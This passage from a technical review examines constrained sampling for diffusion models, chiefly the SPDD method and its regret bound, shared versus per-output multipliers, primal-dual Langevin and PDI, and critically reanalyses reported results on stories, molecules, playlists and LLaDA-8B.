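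The allowance C is also too large. Tomasi and colleagues measured an average σ of 0.71 on text. With that value, a covariance of 0.00001 and δ = 5%, the square-root term in C alone is about 140 million nats. With zero covariance, it is still about 90 million.

The proof has a deeper limitation that tighter algebra wouldn't remove. It treats changes in the log-probabilities as random events that don't depend on which tokens the sampler picks, so the "best policy" in the comparison can't choose *boat* in order to make *dolphin* more likely. In the two-token example, the proof would treat the jump to 80% after A as luck rather than a consequence of choosing A. Even a regret of zero would therefore not show that SPDD matches the KL projection.

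### How well the assumption holds

Tomasi and colleagues tested the smooth-drift assumption on ten samples from the story model, using 128 sampling steps. They followed the log-probabilities at positions that stayed masked from one step to the next, and subtracted the average drift. The covariance between positions was close to zero (about 0.00001). The assumption requires a constant standard deviation, but it varied from about 0.2 to 1.6 over the run.

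The changes weren't normally distributed either. Their kurtosis, a measure of how common extreme values are, was 29, compared with 3 for a normal distribution. Tomasi and colleagues link the large drops in log-probability to moments when the sampler revealed tokens. This would be expected if choices influence later predictions, which is the effect the future term measures. The tiny average covariance is consistent with the clustering of ocean words, since an average over ten stories can easily miss a dependence that shows up mainly in the rare stories about the sea.

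The assumption fits molecules less well. The covariance ranged from 0.03 for the most likely token to 0.39 for less likely ones, and the kurtosis was 80. Nearby positions tended to change together, as one would expect from the paired brackets and ring markers in SMILES. Tomasi and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is an approximation here and that the regret bound is probably loose.

They also report that their bound held at 96.9% of steps in a real run. The bound they checked is a floor on SPDD's own objective at each step, although they describe the check as a test of the regret bound, which is a ceiling on SPDD's loss relative to the best policy. The floor comes from an intermediate result in the proof. It equals what the current λ would achieve with the network's predictions at the all-mask start, minus an allowance for drift. The check therefore shows that the predictions rarely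 deteriorated by more than the allowance. It can't measure regret because it doesn't compare SPDD with a better policy.

The run was also smaller than the main experiment, with 128 positions, 96 steps, four samples, a target of five ocean words and η = 0.5. The reported 96.9% corresponds to 93 of the 96 steps. On the other three, the objective fell around 3 units below the floor, while elsewhere it was up to 60 units above it. Summed over the run, the objective was −936 and the floor was −1,281. Even at these milder settings, the first term of the actual regret bound contains e^5,904.

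## Is the constraint met by each output or by the average over outputs?

The scope of the multiplier determines which outputs are averaged together to meet the target. Suppose a service receives two kinds of story prompt equally often. The base model writes a sea story 40% of the time after a prompt about a harbour and 5% of the time after one about a kitchen. The target is 50% sea stories. With a separate multiplier for each kind of prompt, sea stories have to make up 50% of the output for each kind. With one shared multiplier, they make up 78% of the output after harbour prompts and 22% after kitchen prompts, which also averages 50%.

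The shared multiplier produces a KL divergence of 0.24 nats per story, compared with 0.43 for the separate ones. With the shared multiplier, an extra sea story adds 1.68 nats at the margin after any prompt, so most of the increase happens after harbour prompts, where the base model needs the least change. With separate multipliers, an extra sea story adds 2.94 nats after kitchen prompts, even though one after harbour prompts would add only 0.41. But under the shared multiplier, someone who sends only kitchen prompts gets a sea story about one time in five, even when the service meets its overall target.

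### SPDD corrects each story separately

In SPDD, each story has its own multiplier, which starts at λ₀ and changes only in response to that story's count of ocean words. With η = 2 and λ₀ = 0.5, a story one word behind its quota has a multiplier of 3.7, which multiplies the odds of an ocean word by 40. A story one word ahead has a multiplier of 0.07, which multiplies the odds by 1.07. The sampler therefore pushes a kitchen story toward ocean words until it catches up, and leaves a sea story almost alone. A surplus in one story can't make up for a shortage in another, because the slack is computed separately for each story.

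This feedback should pack the counts closely around the target, whereas the KL projection for an average constraint need not. If ocean words were rare and independent, the base model's counts would follow a Poisson distribution. Tilting a Poisson distribution gives another Poisson distribution with a higher mean. The projection's counts would then have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 3.2, and about 54% of stories would contain at least ten ocean words.

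In real stories, ocean words cluster, which widens the projection's spread. In an invented population, 3% of base stories are about the sea and average 6.8 ocean words, while the rest average 0.1, with Poisson counts in both groups. This population averages 0.3 ocean words per story, and about one story in 220 has ten or more, close to the figures for the real model. In its projection, 83% of stories are about the sea and average about 12 ocean words, while the other 17% have almost none.

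| Distribution of stories | Mean count | Standard deviation | Share reaching ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL projection, independent words | 10 | 3.2 | 54% |
| KL projection, invented clustered population | 10 | 5.4 | 63% |
| Same population, keeping only stories with ten or more | 11.1 | 1.4 | 100% |
| SPDD, accumulated slack, η = 2 | 11.0 | 1.7 | 92% |

The SPDD row comes from Tomasi and colleagues. They label the 1.7 a per-sample standard error, but with 1,000 stories it makes sense only as the standard deviation across stories. The higher mean doesn't explain the pass rate, since a Poisson-distributed count with a mean of 11 would be ten or more only 66% of the time.

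SPDD's output is therefore not the KL projection for the average constraint. This is an inference from the reported figures; Tomasi and colleagues do not state it. One of their comparisons supports it. With instantaneous slack and a step size of 0.1, which gives much weaker feedback, the mean is almost the same at 10.9, but the spread is 5.5 and only 55% of stories reach ten.

The mean and spread of SPDD's counts look more like those of a sampler that discards every story with fewer than ten ocean words, though the stories themselves may still be quite different. In the invented population, discarding those stories gives a divergence of 5.4 nats, compared with 3.8 for the average constraint. Many users would accept the larger divergence because they want ocean words in the story they receive. Tomasi and colleagues also judge success by the share of stories that reach ten ocean words, although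 they state the constraint as an expected value.

A user can also ask for such a share directly, by scoring a story 1 if it reaches ten and 0 otherwise, and setting the target average to 0.92. The projection then raises the combined probability of the passing stories from 0.5% to 92%, with a divergence of about 4.6 nats. Huan and colleagues derive an optimum of this form for their required success rates, then train a model to approximate it. SPDD can't apply this target directly because the score isn't a sum over words.

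SPDD could be made to enforce a true average by generating a batch of stories together and pooling their slack. If one sea story had eighteen ocean words, the others would then need fewer. But the token-level bias would still lack the future-value term, and pooling wouldn't help a user who asks for only one story.

### Shared multipliers for a whole test set

Researchers used shared multipliers at prediction time before anyone applied them to diffusion models. *Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017) studied models that label images with an activity and the person performing it. The cook was a man in 33% of the cooking images in the training data, but the trained model labelled the cook as a man in only 16% of cooking images, amplifying the imbalance.

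The researchers required the share for each activity to stay within five percentage points of its value in the training data. For cooking, the lower limit is 28%. Written as a sum over images, this becomes

0.72 · (images labelled "man") − 0.28 · (images labelled "woman") ≥ 0

Each constraint has a multiplier that all the images share. The algorithm labels every image using the model's scores plus the current multipliers, adds up the violations over the test set, and updates the multipliers by dual ascent, repeating these steps up to 100 times. Once the multipliers are fixed, the images no longer depend on one another, so the original labelling code can process them one at a time.

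In the cooking constraint, the two labels' contributions differ by 1, so a multiplier of λ raises the score of "man" relative to "woman" by λ. This changes the label only where the model scored "woman" higher by less than λ. Because all outputs share the same λ, raising it reverses the model's least certain decisions first.

For cooking, the share of men rose from 16% to 20%, still well short of 28%. Average amplification fell by 40.5% across all activities and by 47.5% on a second task, labelling objects in photographs. Zhao and colleagues report almost no loss of accuracy on either task and acknowledge that satisfying every constraint at once is difficult in practice.

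Their method picks the highest-scoring labels instead of sampling, so it has no constrained distribution to keep close to the original. Picking the top label can also amplify an imbalance by itself. If a model gives "woman" a probability of 67% for every cooking image, this method labels all of them "woman", whereas sampling would label about 67% of them that way.

### Primal-dual Langevin Monte Carlo

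Chamon, Karimi and Korba (2024), in *Constrained Sampling with Primal-Dual Langevin Monte Carlo*, enforce constraints on averages while sampling. They start from Langevin Monte Carlo, a standard way to sample a continuous quantity x whose probability density is proportional to exp(−f(x)). The sampler repeatedly moves x a small step in the direction that decreases f and adds random noise. Over time, the share of samples in each region roughly matches that region's probability.

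To make the average of a function g zero or less, they add λ · g to f and update λ after each move:

x ← x − η · ∇( f(x) + λ · g(x) ) + √(2η) · noise

λ ← max(0, λ + η · g(x))

The gradient ∇ gives the uphill direction. An exact target uses the same rule without the maximum, because its multiplier may be negative.

Exact dual ascent would need the average of g under the current tilt. This sampler instead uses the value of g at the current point, a very noisy estimate whose noise averages out as the chain grows. Like SPDD, the method updates λ from one running record, but the record covers a long series of complete samples rather than the tokens of a single story. A sample that satisfies the constraint with room to spare can therefore offset one that violates it.

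The first convergence theorem in the paper bounds the KL divergence between the chain's distribution and the constrained optimum. Averaged over K steps, and as long as the multipliers stay bounded, the divergence is at most

C₁ · η + C₂ / (η · K)

for constants C₁ and C₂. A smaller step size reduces the first term but increases the second. With η proportional to 1/√K, the whole bound falls as 1/√K, so halving it takes four times as many steps. The theorem requires f and g to be convex, which excludes any density with several separate peaks. Chamon and colleagues handle a broader class of densities by running many Langevin steps before each update of λ. In one case they describe, with f strongly convex and g between −1 and 1, the constant that governs the convergence speed may shrink in proportion to exp(−2λ). A strong constraint can therefore make the guarantee very slow.

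Their fairness example samples the parameters of a statistical model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Without constraints, the average predicted probability of earning that much is 26.2% for men and 5% for women. They require each group's average to be no more than one percentage point below the whole population's. With this constraint, the averages become 18.1% and 15.1%, and accuracy falls from 84% to 82%. These figures imply a population average of about 17%, so the average for women is still roughly a point below the limit.

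The average here is over people and over sampled sets of parameters, so one sampled model may treat women worse than the limit allows if other sampled models compensate. This is acceptable when the final prediction averages all the sampled models, but not when someone deploys only one.

The final multipliers were about 160 for women and zero for men, so only the constraint for women affected the result. Chamon and colleagues interpret multipliers the same way in a hypothetical stock market where every share's average return is 20% higher. The multipliers showed that, under the original model, returns were hardest to raise for Nvidia and the drugmaker Eli Lilly. Constraining only those two shares produced nearly the same distribution of returns for all the shares as constraining every one.

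The method can also impose a hard rule approximately, by requiring the average violation to be zero. In a test that restricted a two-dimensional normal distribution to a disc, 1.8% of its samples still fell outside. A competing method that moves every stray sample back to the disc placed almost 25% of its samples on the edge, where only 0.14% should have been. Correcting outputs individually tends to pile them up at the limit, as with SPDD's story counts, which gather just above ten.

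### Primal-dual inference

Primal-dual inference (PDI), the method of Hadou and colleagues, moves the shared multiplier into a diffusion sampler for continuous quantities. This sampler starts from random noise and removes a little at each step until a finished sample remains. The target distribution minimises an average cost f₀ minus β times the entropy, subject to the average of each constraint function f being zero or less. For a given λ, the best distribution is proportional to

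exp( −( f₀(x) + λ · f(x) ) / β )

The energy is the exponent without its minus sign. At each denoising step, the sampler estimates the finished samples and uses the average violation across these estimates to update the λ shared by the group. One prediction per sample gives both the estimate and the denoising direction.

Checking the constraints on estimates of the finished samples introduces a bias. Suppose a radio transmitter will be at full power in half of the finished samples and off in the other half. Early in sampling, the estimate for each sample is close to half power, but the data rate at half power is generally not the average of the rates at full power and zero power.

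The first of two theorems bounds the error in the final multiplier after T steps:

|λ_T − λ*|² ≤ ρᵀ · |λ₀ − λ*|² + (2η/ϑ) · G² + (2η/ϑ) · Σₛ ρ^(T−1−s) · |eₛ|²

Here λ* is the optimal multiplier, G is the largest possible size of the violations, eₛ is the error in the estimated violation at step s, and ρ = 1 − ηϑ/2, where ϑ is a lower bound on the curvature of the dual function. The first term is the remaining error from the starting value, the second comes from taking steps of finite size, and the third sums the estimation errors, giving recent ones the most weight.

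The wireless experiment uses η = 0.05 and T = 500. If ϑ were 1, an error made 100 steps before the end would have 8% of the weight of one made at the last step, and the starting value would hardly matter. If ϑ were 0.01, 88% of the initial squared error would remain in the bound. The theorem is therefore informative only if every combination of constraints varies enough from sample to sample.

The second theorem compares PDI with an ideal sampler that uses λ* throughout. With a step size proportional to 1/√T, the KL divergence between their outputs is at most the sum of a term that falls as 1/√T and a second term that may remain however many steps are taken. The second term depends on errors in the estimated finished samples, the network and the sampling process. A corollary uses this result to bound the average violation. If the ideal sampler were perfect and the divergence from it were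 0.02, no average violation could exceed 0.2 · G.

PDI also has a timing advantage over SPDD. Hadou and colleagues prove that the multiplier λ has little influence on the denoising direction while the samples are still mostly noise. λ can therefore change a lot before it has much effect on the samples. But in a masked diffusion model, the first tokens become permanent while SPDD's multiplier is still adjusting. PDI's advantage depends on the noise schedule, and with two of the four schedules that Hadou and colleagues tried, the samples did not meet the constraints.

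### Where averaging helps

Some constraints can be met only on average. For example, two radio users who interfere with each other might each need a data rate of 0.6. If both transmit, each gets 0.4. If only one transmits, that user gets 1.4 and the other gets nothing. Neither option gives both users 0.6, but alternating between the two users gives each an average of 0.7.

The wireless experiment is a larger version of this problem, with 200 transmitter–receiver pairs and a minimum average rate of 0.6 bits per second per hertz. Each sample is a set of transmission powers, and the goal is to maximise the total rate.

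| Method | Mean rate | Rate at the 5th percentile | Minimum-rate constraints met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 2.96 | 0.24 | 85.6% |
| PDI with a trained network | 2.80 | 0.61 | 95.5% |
| PDI without a trained network | 2.84 | 0.61 | 95.5% |
| Primal-dual Langevin | 2.64 | 0.64 | 96.2% |
| Projecting each sample | 2.59 | 0.51 | 91.9% |
| Imitating expert solutions | 2.48 | 0.83 | 99.3% |

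PDI's mean rate is about 5% lower than the unconstrained mean rate, but it serves the worst-off users much better. Primal-dual Langevin satisfies slightly more constraints than PDI, and a diffusion model trained to imitate expert solutions satisfies many more, but both have lower mean rates.

The Langevin comparison nearly tests shared against separate multipliers, because Hadou and colleagues gave each Langevin sample its own multiplier. They also made the step size for λ 10,000 times that for x, whereas Chamon and colleagues' algorithm uses the same step size for both. A multiplier that changes slowly averages over many points the chain visits, but one that changes quickly responds to the current point and corrects it individually.

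Hadou and colleagues attribute the lower mean rate to this stricter enforcement. That is plausible, but the methods also explore differently. In a separate test on an artificial distribution with 12 peaks, most Langevin samples either settled on the peak nearest their starting point or gathered at one particular peak, while PDI's samples moved between peaks. A cleaner test would compare PDI using a shared multiplier with PDI using a separate multiplier for each sample.

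The experiment with frozen multipliers doesn't settle this, because freezing λ removed only its changes over time, and all samples in a group still shared it. Freezing λ at its average over the run gave results closer to the full method's than freezing it at its final value did.

The portfolio experiment is less convincing. PDI without a trained network had the highest expected return of the constrained samplers, 0.177, compared with 0.133 for primal-dual Langevin. The unconstrained sampler reached 0.199. But putting equal amounts in all 500 assets returned 0.221, met every sector limit, and exceeded the variance limits by at most 0.0007 on average. The results table lists a diversification violation of 440 for this equal-weight portfolio, which is probably an error, because no portfolio can be more diversified under the paper's formula. The equal-weight portfolio is a single portfolio, so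 it doesn't provide the variety that the entropy term rewards, but its return and constraint results give little reason to use a sampler.

### Using a shared multiplier with a pretrained model

Neither version of PDI can steer an arbitrary pretrained model. PDI-Net uses a network that must be trained to accept λ as an input. PDI-MC avoids this training but needs a known energy function. It computes each denoising direction from random candidates for the finished sample, which it weights using that function. An engineer can write down an energy function for a radio network, but nobody has one for good children's stories. In both versions the reference distribution is uniform over the allowed values of x, so the entropy term favours variety rather than closeness to a model's learned behaviour.

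Hadou and colleagues also derive the exact correction that an unconstrained diffusion sampler would need. It is the gradient of the log of the average of exp(−λ · f/β) over the possible finished samples, and it is the continuous counterpart of the future-value term that SPDD leaves out. PDI-Net learns denoising directions that include this correction, so the network must be given λ during training.

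In *Inference-Time Attribute Distribution Alignment for Unconditional Diffusion*, Luan, Ng and Ling (2026) steer a pretrained model's outputs toward a population target without changing its weights or using a Lagrange multiplier. They generate a batch of images together and add a small perturbation to each image at every denoising step. They choose the perturbations to bring the batch's mix of attributes, such as the balance between demographic groups, close to a target mix, while penalising large perturbations.

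The images in a batch influence one another only through this final mix, so how each is adjusted depends on how the others turn out. Changing the target requires no retraining, and in image tests the method of Luan and colleagues matched target mixes better than the baselines did. But it has to adjust the perturbations over repeated passes through the sampling process, and it needs an attribute classifier that supplies gradients. Gradients can't pass through text sampled as discrete tokens, so the method doesn't transfer directly to the ocean stories.

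## How well does it work on text, molecules and playlists?

Tomasi and colleagues tested SPDD on children's stories, molecules and playlists. They trained one masked diffusion model for each and compared several ways of sampling from it without changing its weights. SPDD had the highest pass rate on all three, although its lead on playlists was 0.1 percentage points.

| | Stories | Molecules | Playlists | Sampling time |
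|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 142M weights | 21.9M weights | size not given | |
| Training data | 50,000 TinyStories texts | 1M ZINC20 molecules | proprietary listening data | |
| Outputs per method | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 for each of five subgenres | |
| Pass rate | stories with ten or more ocean words | strings that are valid and weigh at least 350 | tracks tagged with the subgenre | |
| Unconstrained | 0.5% | 29.4% | 1.1% | 1.00× |
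| Fixed bias | 81.9% (0.706) | 41.4% (0.019) | 1.7% (0.003) | 1.03× |
| D-CBG | 0.0% (0.127) | 42.8% (0.035) | 1.9% (0.115) | 1.09× |
| CDD | 38.0% (0.221) | 42.2% (0.034) | 9.2% (0.779) | 7.28× |
| SPDD | 92.1% (0.420) | 48.5% (0.096) | 9.3% (0.355) | 1.03× |

The numbers in brackets are KL divergences from the unconstrained model's output, calculated from how often each token appears. (For molecules, an appendix gives 0.048 for D-CBG and 0.025 for CDD.)

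The fixed bias favours the same tokens as SPDD but at a constant strength, α, so it is the best baseline for testing whether updating the multiplier helps. CDD takes seven times as long because it corrects the model's predictions in an inner optimisation loop at every step.

Discrete classifier-based guidance (D-CBG) needs a second network, a classifier trained to recognise the desired property. In principle, the sampler tries each candidate token, uses the classifier to compute the probability of the property with that token in place, and multiplies the token's probability by the result raised to a power γ. Doing this for 8,192 tokens at every position would be far too slow, so D-CBG uses the classifier's gradient to estimate all the results at once, treating the classifier as linear near the current sequence.

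### Stories

Without a constraint, it takes about 200 attempts to produce one story with ten ocean words. SPDD takes 1.1 times as long as sampling a single unconstrained story, the fixed bias takes 1.3 times as long, and CDD takes 19 times as long.

With the fixed bias at α = 2, stories average 19.2 ocean words, yet 18% of them still have fewer than ten. A bias of 2 multiplies a word's odds by 7.4, so if ocean words occurred independently, the average would rise only from 0.3 to about 2.2. Presumably it reaches 19.2 because each ocean word makes later ones more likely, and the bias then multiplies those higher odds. Stories that start on a sea theme therefore accumulate many ocean words, while others never take up the theme. SPDD limits this by adjusting the multiplier separately for each story.

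D-CBG averages 0.1 ocean words, even fewer than the unconstrained model. Tomasi and colleagues explain that the gradient estimate is too smooth to single out 18 words in a vocabulary of 8,192. The classifier may also have had few examples to learn from, if stories with ten ocean words are as rare in its training data as in the model's output.

CDD's 38% is weak evidence of what the method could do with more tuning. *Constrained Language Generation with Discrete Diffusion Models* (2025), the paper that introduced CDD, reports no violations in any of its experiments. In the story test, CDD averages 8.1 ocean words, so its inner loop usually stops short of the target. The loop may have needed more iterations, or it may handle word counts less well than the constraints in the original paper.

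SPDD reduces fluency only slightly by the available measures. Perplexity, which is lower when a separate language model finds the text more predictable, rises from 24.7 to 25.3. Dist-2, the share of two-token sequences that are distinct, falls from 0.187 to 0.175. But neither measure is very sensitive to nonsense. Instantaneous slack with η = 0.5 has a perplexity of 23.0, better than the unconstrained model, although it produced the garbled sentence about a dolphin's tail. Dist-2 is 0.318 for CDD and 0.336 for D-CBG, far above the unconstrained model. Tomasi and colleagues don't explain these high values, and they report no human ratings.

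They also prompted GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, to write ocean stories. All of the stories passed, with an average of 31.5 ocean words, a Dist-2 of 0.082 and a KL divergence of 2.852. That divergence is measured from the small story model, so part of it reflects general differences between the two models' writing. A fairer baseline would be GPT-4.1-mini's own stories without the ocean request. Prompting a capable model is the obvious solution for someone who just wants a story with plenty of sea in it. The case for SPDD depends on situations where prompting isn't available or the amount of ocean content matters.

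### Changing the step size and the target

With accumulated slack, the rule used for the main results, the pass rate depends heavily on the step size η. It rises from 20.5% at η = 0.1 to 46.9% at 0.5, 67.6% at 1 and 92.1% at 2, the largest step size tested. The KL divergence rises from 0.281 to 0.420 over the same range.

With instantaneous slack, 55.2% of stories pass at η = 0.1 and all of them pass from η = 0.5 upwards, but at those higher values the stories average more than 21 ocean words and the KL divergence is about 0.9. Optimistic slack gives almost identical results. Tomasi and colleagues write that its forecast helps at η = 0.1, raising the pass rate from 49% with instantaneous slack to 53%. However, their results table lists 55.2% for instantaneous slack, so the forecast has no visible benefit there.

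The table below gives the results for accumulated slack at different targets, with η held at 0.5. The fourth column is estimated from the reported means and spreads, assuming roughly normal counts, except at the target of ten, where it was measured.

| Target | Average ocean words | Reported pass rate | Share reaching the target | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.3 | 11.5% | about 74% | 0.260 |
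| 10 | 9.6 | 45.1% | 45% | 0.372 |
| 15 | 13.1 | 93.1% | about 29% | 0.475 |
| 20 | 16.9 | 99.5% | about 14% | 0.625 |

All four reported pass rates make sense if they count stories with at least *ten* ocean words, whatever the target was. When the target is twenty, stories average 16.9 ocean words with a standard deviation of 2.4, so the 99.5% pass rate can't be the share that reached twenty. Tomasi and colleagues read the rates as the share of stories that reached their own target, and conclude that the method barely acts when the target is five but succeeds when it is twenty. Under the ten-word reading, that share falls as the target rises, as one would expect from a small step size.

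The table suggests that setting the target higher than needed can help in practice. A target of fifteen with η = 0.5 gives ten or more ocean words in 93.1% of stories, which is about the same share as a target of ten with η = 2, but it has a slightly higher KL divergence.

### What the reported KL divergence measures

The theory behind SPDD concerns minimising the KL divergence between distributions over whole outputs, but the reported figure is a unigram KL. It is computed by pooling all the stories and comparing how often each token appears with its frequency in the unconstrained model's output. Shuffling the words within every story, or moving all the ocean words into half of the stories, would leave it unchanged.

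The unigram KL can even be lower for the worse sampler. The lowest value possible with an average of 11 ocean words is about 0.11 nats. A sampler reaches it by making the 18 listed words more common and leaving the relative frequencies of all other words unchanged, which could mean inserting dolphins into stories about kitchens. Stories that are really about the sea also mention boats and sand more often and ovens less often, and these changes raise the unigram KL. SPDD's value of 0.420 could therefore be higher than the minimum because its stories are really about the sea, or because the bias distorts them in undesirable ways.

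Even taken at face value, the figures don't show that SPDD stays closer to the base model than the other methods do. The unigram KL mostly rises with the number of ocean words. SPDD has a lower KL than the fixed bias (0.420 against 0.706), but it also produces fewer ocean words per story (11 against 19.2). The "early" variant of SPDD with η = 0.5 averages 19.6 ocean words, and its KL is 0.828, higher than the fixed bias's. With weaker steering, CDD does better than accumulated slack, passing 38.0% of stories with a KL of 0.221, while SPDD with η = 0.1 passes 20.5% with a KL of 0.281.

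The experiments don't compare SPDD with a fixed bias tuned to average 11 ocean words. The nearest substitute is instantaneous slack with η = 0.1, whose multiplier changes relatively little during a story. Its average count and its KL of 0.412 are almost the same as in SPDD's main setting, but far fewer of its stories pass. A tuned fixed bias would probably do about as well as this substitute, or somewhat worse. If so, updating the multiplier makes the counts more consistent from story to story, which is valuable, but doesn't bring the output closer to the base model.

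A better measure would have been easy to collect, because the sampler can compute each drawn token's probability both with and without the bias. By the chain rule for KL divergence, summing the log of the ratio of the biased to the unbiased probability over a run, then averaging over many runs, estimates the divergence between the biased and unbiased sampling processes. This divergence is an upper bound on the divergence between the two distributions of finished stories, and it would allow a proper comparison of SPDD with any fixed bias.

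### Molecules

The molecule model is at a disadvantage because about 40% of its strings are invalid even without a constraint. An invalid string has no molecular weight, so it counts as a failure. Dividing the pass rate by the share of valid strings gives the pass rate among valid strings, which separates missed constraints from invalid output.

| Method | Valid | Valid and at least 350 | Share of valid molecules reaching 350 | Mean weight | QED |
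|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 59.9% | 29.4% | 49% | 330 | 0.648 |
| Fixed bias, α = 2 | 59.1% | 33.1% | 56% | 348 | 0.649 |
| Fixed bias, α = 5 | 59.6% | 41.4% | 69% | 382 | 0.598 |
| D-CBG, γ = 5 | 54.8% | 42.8% | 78% | 412 | 0.544 |
| CDD | 59.7% | 42.2% | 71% | 382 | 0.624 |
| SPDD | 49.9% | 48.5% | 97% | 473 | 0.504 |

Almost every valid molecule from SPDD is heavy enough. Enforcing the weight constraint more strongly could hardly raise the pass rate, because it can't exceed the validity rate, and stronger enforcement produces more malformed strings. SPDD's molecules also overshoot the minimum weight by 123 daltons on average and score worse on drug-likeness (QED).

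With α = 5, the fixed bias gives a mean weight of 382, much nearer to the target of 350 than SPDD's 473, although Tomasi and colleagues criticise the fixed bias for pushing the mean well past the target because it has no feedback. If the requirement were an average of 350, as in the theory, a fixed bias slightly above 2 would meet it with almost no loss of validity or drug-likeness.

Rejection sampling is a serious alternative here, although the experiments don't include it. The unconstrained model produces a valid molecule of at least 350 about once in 3.4 attempts, and SPDD about once in 2.1. Sampling from the unconstrained model and discarding the failures would therefore take only about 1.6 times as long as SPDD, and would give the exact constrained distribution. Guidance has a larger advantage when the property is rarer, which is why SPDD looks so much better on stories.

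Tomasi and colleagues report the best of seven SPDD configurations. They say that each method's setting has the highest pass rate among those with at least 50% validity, but SPDD's validity is 49.9%. With 1,000 samples, each pass rate has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. SPDD's 5.7-point lead over D-CBG is too large to be just luck from picking the best of seven runs, but SPDD also has lower validity, lower drug-likeness and a higher KL.

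### Two constraints at once

A further test added a minimum number of nitrogen and oxygen atoms to the weight requirement. With a minimum of five, 20.2% of the unconstrained model's strings meet both requirements. SPDD raises this to 38.1%, and a D-CBG classifier trained on the combined requirement reaches 36.5%. But SPDD's validity falls to 38.7%, compared with 53.4% for D-CBG.

SPDD's 1.6-point lead in pass rate is smaller than the noise. Its figure also comes from the best of eleven configurations. If all eleven were equally good, picking the highest score would inflate the result by about 2.4 points on average, more than the lead itself.

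SPDD does better when the minimum is eight atoms. Heavy molecules tend to have more nitrogen and oxygen, so a method that targets only weight can satisfy the looser requirement by accident, but not the stricter one. CDD, which Tomasi and colleagues ran on weight alone, meets both requirements 16.8% of the time, compared with 25.1% for the combined D-CBG classifier, 27.0% for a fixed bias with α = 2, and 34.4% for SPDD. Only 35.9% of SPDD's strings are valid, so nearly all the valid ones pass. The fixed bias was tested only at α = 2, although α = 5 had worked better on weight alone.

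SPDD's clearest practical advantage over D-CBG is that adding a constraint requires only another multiplier and a table of contributions, whereas D-CBG has to retrain its combined classifier whenever the requirements change.

The baselines also have an unexplained inconsistency. The unconstrained model reaches a weight of 350 in 29.4% of strings in the single-constraint experiment but in only 21.4% and 21.8% in the two-constraint experiments, even though the model and threshold are the same. With 1,000 strings each, chance is very unlikely to explain the difference, so results from different experiments shouldn't be compared directly.

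In a separate test with the benzene motif, SPDD raised the share of strings containing the ring from 29.9% to 40.3%, but validity fell from 64.4% to 56.9%.

### Playlists

The playlist pass rate is the share of generated tracks that belong to the requested subgenre. SPDD's 9.3% is about three tracks per 30-track playlist, up from about one track in every three playlists. The average covers reggaeton, k-pop, synthwave, bossa nova and thrash metal.

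CDD does equally well on this measure, but its KL is more than twice as high and its playlists are less varied. Token diversity, which measures the variety of track clusters, is 0.368 for CDD, 0.513 for SPDD and 0.497 for the unconstrained model.

These are weak settings. In a smaller test on 200 k-pop sessions, Tomasi and colleagues applied more pressure.

| Method | K-pop tracks | Token diversity |
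|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 5.2% | 0.475 |
| Fixed bias, α = 5 | 20.7% | 0.452 |
| D-CBG | 6.1% | 0.317 |
| CDD | 50.3% | 0.090 |
| SPDD, η = 5 | 36.7% | 0.380 |

CDD delivers the most k-pop by drawing on very few clusters. For synthwave, the average distance between two CDD playlists is 0.028 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap), so almost every listener gets the same music. SPDD includes slightly fewer synthwave tracks, 20.9% compared with CDD's 24.8%, but the average distance between its playlists is 0.952.

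In the k-pop results, the fixed bias with α = 5 quadruples the share of k-pop and loses less diversity than SPDD. Tomasi and colleagues call the fixed bias "essentially passive" on playlists, but they base this on its 1.7% in the main comparison, where α was 2. Nobody has reported results for α = 8 or 10, so it is unclear whether SPDD would still be ahead at equal diversity.

D-CBG's results show that an indirect score can be misleading. Scored by cluster, 94.0% of its choices match k-pop, but only 6.1% of the tracks do. Most clusters with any k-pop contain only a little, so the track the system picks from them is usually from another genre.

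More of the requested genre also means a worse match with what listeners went on to play. NDCG, a standard measure of this match, gives more credit for correct tracks near the top of the list. It falls from 0.378 without a constraint to 0.306 with SPDD, while CDD scores 0.439. Much of SPDD's drop probably comes from front-loading, a variant that places the requested genre first. At η = 0.5, front-loading cuts the NDCG of the first five tracks from 0.189 to 0.052. Strong guidance also reduces the variety of artists. The number of different artists is 43.6% of the number of tracks in an unconstrained playlist, but 30.5% in a thrash metal playlist with η = 5.

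Outsiders can't check any of this, because the playlist data are proprietary. The story and molecule datasets are public.

### Larger diffusion language models

All three models are small. To see whether SPDD scales, Tomasi and colleagues applied it without further training to LLaDA-8B, an open-weight masked diffusion model with 8 billion parameters. All 1,000 stories passed, with an average of 14.1 ocean words, but many degenerated into strings like "ocean ocean ocean", and Dist-2 was 0.125. Perplexity fell to 8.6 because a repeated word is easy to predict.

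With the simple sampling procedure used in the test, LLaDA-8B repeated itself even without the constraint, and the bias made the repetition worse. LLaDA-8B's unconstrained Dist-2 is not reported, so how much worse is unknown. The test shows that SPDD can force words into a large model's output, but not that the output is usable.

Other work suggests that a weak enough logit bias can be usable at this scale. *DLM-SWAI* (An and Han, 2026) added a fixed bias to LLaDA-8B and to Dream-7B, a masked diffusion model of similar size. It scored every token by, for example, how much more common the token is in advanced texts than in elementary ones. On LLaDA-8B, an AI judge found that 56.5% of 200 outputs had the requested reading level, compared with 34.9% when the request was only in the prompt. Guessing among the three levels would give 33%. Perplexity was 43.1 with the bias and 40.3 with the prompt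 alone.

Accuracy kept rising as the bias got stronger, but beyond the chosen strengths the text collapsed into repetition. For LLaDA-8B, the chosen strength and a cap on the scores limit the bias on any token to 5.6. With the settings from the main story experiment, SPDD's multiplier exceeds 5.6 once a story is 1.2 ocean words behind its quota. The two biases aren't strictly comparable, since one covers 18 words and the other the whole vocabulary, but excessive strength is a plausible cause of the repetition of "ocean".

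An and Han identify another mechanism that could contribute. Their sampler measures confidence after adding the bias, so it tends to fill in the favoured tokens early, and later predictions build on them. Lowering the cap on λ, or calculating confidence without the bias, might therefore help SPDD on large models.

The trade-off between control and fluency also appears when the sampler doesn't change the model's probabilities. In *Token Commitment as a Control Surface for Steering Masked Diffusion Generation* (2026), Aigueperse, Buurmeijer and colleagues changed only which predicted tokens LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B made permanent. Their sampler deletes each predicted token in turn, measures how far the target score for the whole text drops, and gives priority to the tokens that cause the largest drops. Increasing this priority raised both the target score and the perplexity in every configuration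 they tested. The method needs many more score evaluations than SPDD, but it works for properties such as sentiment that don't split into a sum over tokens.

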